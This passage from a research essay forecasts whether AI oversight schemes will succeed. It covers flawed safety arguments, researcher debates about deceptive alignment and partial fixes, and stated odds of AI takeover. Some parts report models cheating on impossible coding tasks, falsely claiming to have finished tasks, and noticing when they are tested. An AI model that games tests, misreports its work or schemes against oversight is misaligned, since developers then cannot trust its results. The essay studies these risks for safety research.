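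P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of having a flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

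One in a thousand is probably too low for the chance that a paper's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a 1999 analysis that helped persuade people that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory wouldn't create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

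The argument that the collider was safe had a gap. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the conclusion still held, much as the four colour theorem did despite Kempe's mistake.

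Ord and colleagues say their correction matters mainly for very small probabilities, which is true if flaws are rare. An estimate of 10% might become 10.001%, which hardly anyone would care about. But flaws can be common, as with the post-quantum schemes that passed a first round of review, a quarter of which later failed. Suppose a safety case gives a 1% chance of failure, but there is a 25% chance that its argument is flawed and a 20% chance of failure if it is. The overall chance of failure is then about 6%, a big difference for a developer aiming at 1%.

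"Probing the Improbable" suggests splitting the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Debate research has had trouble with at least two of these. The error in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate was a calculation error. The 2018 assumption of unlimited computing power was part of the model, so checking the proof more carefully would not have exposed it. If the chances for the three parts are 95%, 80% and 95%, the argument has a 72% chance of being sound. A proof in Lean could raise the chance that the calculations are correct to nearly 100%, but the argument's chance of being sound would rise only to 76%.

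Independent arguments give more protection against undiscovered flaws. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, they first argued that any black hole would quickly decay. If that was wrong, it would probably keep an electric charge, and we would already know from charged black holes made by cosmic rays that these are harmless. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. Safety cases for AI could have the same structure, provided the arguments don't all rest on one premise.

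### Counting the same doubt twice

A forecast may already allow for problems not yet found, in which case correcting it again makes it too low. For example, a forecaster might give researchers an 80% chance of solving the known problems, take off a quarter of that for surprises, and announce 60%. A reader who uses 60% for *S* and multiplies it by 0.41, the factor given by the reader's values of *m* and *p*, gets about 25%. The correct value of *S* is 80%, which gives 33%. One way to avoid this mistake is to ask the forecaster what figure they would give if they knew that no more problems would turn up.

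The rule for flawed arguments can cause the same confusion, because a hidden flaw in the case for a scheme is often also an unseen problem with the scheme, as obfuscated arguments were. A forecaster who has already multiplied by exp(−*m*(1 − *p*)) should use the rule only for other doubts, such as whether the formula describes research well at all. Those doubts may raise the forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the formula is badly wrong, and would give even odds if it were, should move from 24% to about 32%.

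### Whether partial fixes can add risk

The forecasts so far have assumed that solving a problem always helps. Joe Collman and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether it does in 2024, after Shah and others at Google DeepMind published a study in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. Collman thought research like this might well make a catastrophe more likely.

In most engineering, Collman argued, people who can build something also understand it, so their list of ways it could go wrong is more or less complete. Companies, regulators and risk managers have adapted to this, mostly without noticing. But developers can build AI systems without understanding them, so their lists may be missing a lot. Work on the listed problems then makes people feel much safer while removing only part of the danger. They may deploy sooner, trust AI-written safety research too much, or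 stop pushing for stronger measures and international coordination. Worrying too much about some other risk doesn't make up for this, because it gives no protection against the one they missed. Car makers can learn from crashes, but a single AI failure might be impossible to recover from. Collman was most concerned about careful, well-informed people who are slightly overconfident, since he thought humanity's chances were poor anyway if reckless developers could carry on unconstrained.

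Shah replied that this argument would condemn most safety work in most fields. He doubted that the people who put seat belts in cars had thought much about whether drivers would respond by taking more risks, and such work still reduced the total risk. He accepted that the effect could make some research harmful on balance, but not that it was large enough to change what researchers should do. He also thought Collman had conflated the claim that people take more risks when they feel safer with the claim that weak safety measures use up the political will for strong ones. Shah believed he was more optimistic than most safety researchers at AI labs about the will to pay for safety. But he doubted that the stronger measures were feasible, so he didn't think working on weaker ones gave up much. For example, he put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%. He also expected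 that stopping all work on building safe AI would have very little effect on how fast the world developed AI.

Collman and Shah ended up disagreeing about a more basic question, whether technical work could reduce the risk by itself. Shah thought it could. Collman expected disaster without an impressive amount of international coordination, even with the technical progress researchers were likely to make in time. Shah agreed that on Collman's view much technical work, including debate, would look harmful.

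Whether a partial fix lowers overall risk depends on how much it raises the chance that developers deploy the system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fix cuts a system's chance of catastrophic failure if deployed from 50% to 40%. If the fix also raises the chance of deployment from 50% to 60%, the overall risk falls from 25% to 24%. If it raises the chance of deployment to 70%, the overall risk rises to 28%. The break-even point is a 62.5% chance of deployment. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly developers respond to fixes like these, so neither side can show that it is right.

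The late-found problems support Collman's premise better than his conclusion. The debate safety case has to assume that its list of problems is complete, and earlier lists were not. But Buhl and colleagues stated that assumption openly and called their own argument weak, so their argument shouldn't make anyone feel much safer. Shah's seat belt comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because people already knew how car crashes injure passengers.

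### Preparing for surprises

If unseen problems matter this much, researchers have to decide how to prepare for problems they can't describe. Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued about this in the comments on *AGI safety researchers should focus (only/mostly) on deceptive alignment*, a post about systems that pass every check while secretly pursuing another goal. The post now has a more modest title because its author came to think the original message was too strong.

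Wentworth called the advice actively harmful. He thought the most confident prediction anyone can make about advanced AI is that there will be surprises, so survival depends on whether solutions work in situations nobody planned for. Researchers can sometimes understand a component so thoroughly that they can list every assumption behind it, as in a mathematical proof, but he expected this to cover only a small part of what could go wrong. For the rest, he thought they should plan for a wide variety of scenarios. He compared this to writing a software library, for which he used to recommend having at least three uses in mind, as different as possible, because the library would be bad for anything far from those three.

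Hubinger agreed that unknown problems are in some sense the biggest ones, but he didn't think people could do good work on them directly, because good research needs a failure that is as concrete as possible. His best guess was that the surprises would mostly be variations on the problems that already look worst. He expected his guesses about how deception develops inside a model to be wrong. Still, he gave about 60% odds that, if things went badly, people looking back would find that deception had been part of the problem. Wentworth thought that even Hubinger's broad definition of deception left out many of the likely failures.

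Past findings give some support to both views. Barnes found obfuscated arguments in a debate about two water pipes, and ARC worked on ELK using one imaginary vault, so concrete cases do help. The ELK contest also fits Hubinger's guess, since nearly all the new counterexamples were variations on one failure. But the problem of correlated evidence is not a variation on ELK, and researchers recognised it only when they began working on a different task.

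The formula gives some support to Wentworth. Suppose two in three unseen fatal problems are variations on familiar ones, which researchers deal with 90% of the time, and the rest are unlike anything they have studied, which they deal with only 30% of the time. The average is still 70%, and the chance of success is still 24%. Dealing with the familiar kind every time would raise the chance of success to 30%, while dealing with the unfamiliar kind 60% of the time would raise it to 33%. But if Hubinger is right that researchers can't do much about unfamiliar problems, the second improvement may not be possible.

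### Odds that researchers have stated

Few researchers have published odds for a single oversight scheme. Most published figures are about AI safety methods in general, and about quite different events.

| Who, and when | Event | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Collman, 2024 | There is a low-risk way to solve alignment with AI assistants, without a huge slowdown | About 25% |
| Hubinger, early 2024 | Pre-training alone produces a catastrophic problem | 5–10%, revised to 1–5% in late 2025 |
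| Hubinger, early 2024 | Training accidentally selects a misaligned persona, with catastrophic results | 10–15% |
| Hubinger, early 2024 | Training on long real-world tasks produces a catastrophically misaligned agent | 20–25% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% |
| Christiano, 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time | About 10% |

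Christiano's figures come from *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing his return as ARC's executive director. One commenter found the first figure confusing, because Christiano also writes in the post that current AI systems aren't aligned with what people intend, so existing methods seem to have failed already. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He thinks existing methods could still fail in the other 70–80% of cases if developers implement them badly, and that people might find another approach in the 20–30%. The 20–30% figure is close to his overall probability of an AI takeover, which he describes as partly a coincidence.

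Christiano's odds presumably include surprises already, so multiplying them by another factor would count the doubt twice. We can instead work backwards from them. If we treat all existing methods as one scheme and assume that researchers solve every known problem, a 70–80% chance of holding up means that researchers miss only 0.2 to 0.4 fatal problems on average. With *p* at 70%, *m* would be about 1. Someone who believes *m* is 3 should be much more pessimistic than Christiano, unless they think existing methods can make up for each other's failures. Christiano doubts they can, because several of them depend on people recognising malicious behaviour when somebody points it out.

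That is also his case for working on ARC's plan as a backup. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might, for example, cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6%. The reduction is small because ARC will probably fail, and because he counts only success that depends on starting now. He still considers the work an exceptional opportunity, because several gambles this good would together greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks that if this one has failed, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

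In late 2025, Hubinger was more positive about current models, most of which he thought were pretty well aligned, but still worried about later ones. He thought developers hadn't yet met the hard version of oversight, because people could still review directly what models were doing. Using other models to help saved time on long transcripts, but humans could still understand the work. The misaligned behaviour that researchers had seen was also easy to recognise. Success so far was therefore weak evidence about the hard cases. If his three dangers were independent, the chance of at least one would be between 29% and 39%, using the newer figure for pre-training. He doesn't combine the estimates himself, and the dangers probably overlap. The range also leaves out any dangers he couldn't name.

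*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that the field is about 10–20% done and very likely won't finish in time. It compares the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years spent on AI safety so far with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and well over three million for the Apollo programme and the rocketry behind it. This percentage requires some idea of the total work, and problems found late are a reason to doubt that anyone has one.

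### What AI researchers do to the odds

AI systems can also look for problems, which might raise *p* considerably. If researchers find a given fatal problem at a rate of *r* per year and have *T* years before they need the scheme, the chance that they miss it is exp(−*rT*). With *r* = 0.4 and *T* = 3, they find it 70% of the time. If they can answer whatever they find, the chance of success is 24%, as before. If AI doubled *r*, they would find 91% of such problems, and the chance of success would rise to 46%.

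But AI may also shorten the time available. If *T* halved as the rate doubled, the forecast would return to 24%, and if *T* fell to one year, it would drop to 16%. Christiano expects that once existing methods had broken down, people could delay uncontrollable AI by months or years rather than decades, and that immediate threats would take up much of their attention. Hubinger similarly worries that if the hard parts of alignment are left to AI researchers at the end, a race between developers may leave too little time for their work.

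The best evidence for a higher rate comes from cryptography, where AI systems found flaws in 2026 that years of expert review had missed. There is also some evidence from alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. They collected 30 ideas for seven of these behaviours from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

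The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More importantly, Chen and colleagues chose the ten behaviours because each already had several public benchmarks, and contrast them with scalable oversight and ELK, which are hard to supervise. So the study shows AI systems getting good at fixing problems that people have already found and can measure. Its results also fit Wentworth's advice quite well, since methods the agents had optimised on a single benchmark didn't carry over to new tests.

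An AI system may also propose an answer that looks right but is wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives several reasons why people might miss its mistakes. Some may be mistakes that no human researcher would make. For instance, an agent testing whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model know it is being tested. Reviewers may also have to rush through a huge volume of work, and some arguments may use concepts that no person can follow. Even without a hidden aim, current models sometimes misreport what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples.

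Errors can surface after release even in a field where checking is relatively easy. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later, because a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and about 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer can check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain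 possibly serious errors. Most safety arguments have no equivalent of a computer-checked proof, except for their mathematical parts.

For the forecast to account for false answers, *p* has to be the product of three chances: that researchers find the problem, that they propose and accept an answer, and that the answer is correct. This table uses invented numbers, again with three unseen fatal problems.

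| | People alone | People with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a problem | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of accepting some answer to it | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that the accepted answer is correct | 97% | 78% |
| Resulting *p* | 70% | 70% |
| Average number of problems missed or left unanswered | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Average number wrongly thought solved | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Success has a 24% chance in both columns, but with AI researchers most of the remaining problems are ones people believe they have solved. That is worse, because a developer who knows a problem is open can hold back, add monitoring or switch to another scheme. Collman's worry also seems strongest here. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people more competent than oneself, including the risk of hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging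 it. He thinks this sort of risk is more severe with AI, but sees it as something to manage rather than a reason to refuse the help.

It may be safer to rely on AI systems to find problems than to declare them solved. A person can check one counterexample to a scheme by working through the case it describes, whereas accepting a fix means believing that no counterexample remains. Some counterexamples will be too complicated to follow, though, and others will be wrong. Christiano worries that people may not be able to tell whether their AI assistants have identified a real threat or raised a false alarm. Still, a false alarm mostly wastes researchers' time, while accepting a fix that doesn't work could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system.
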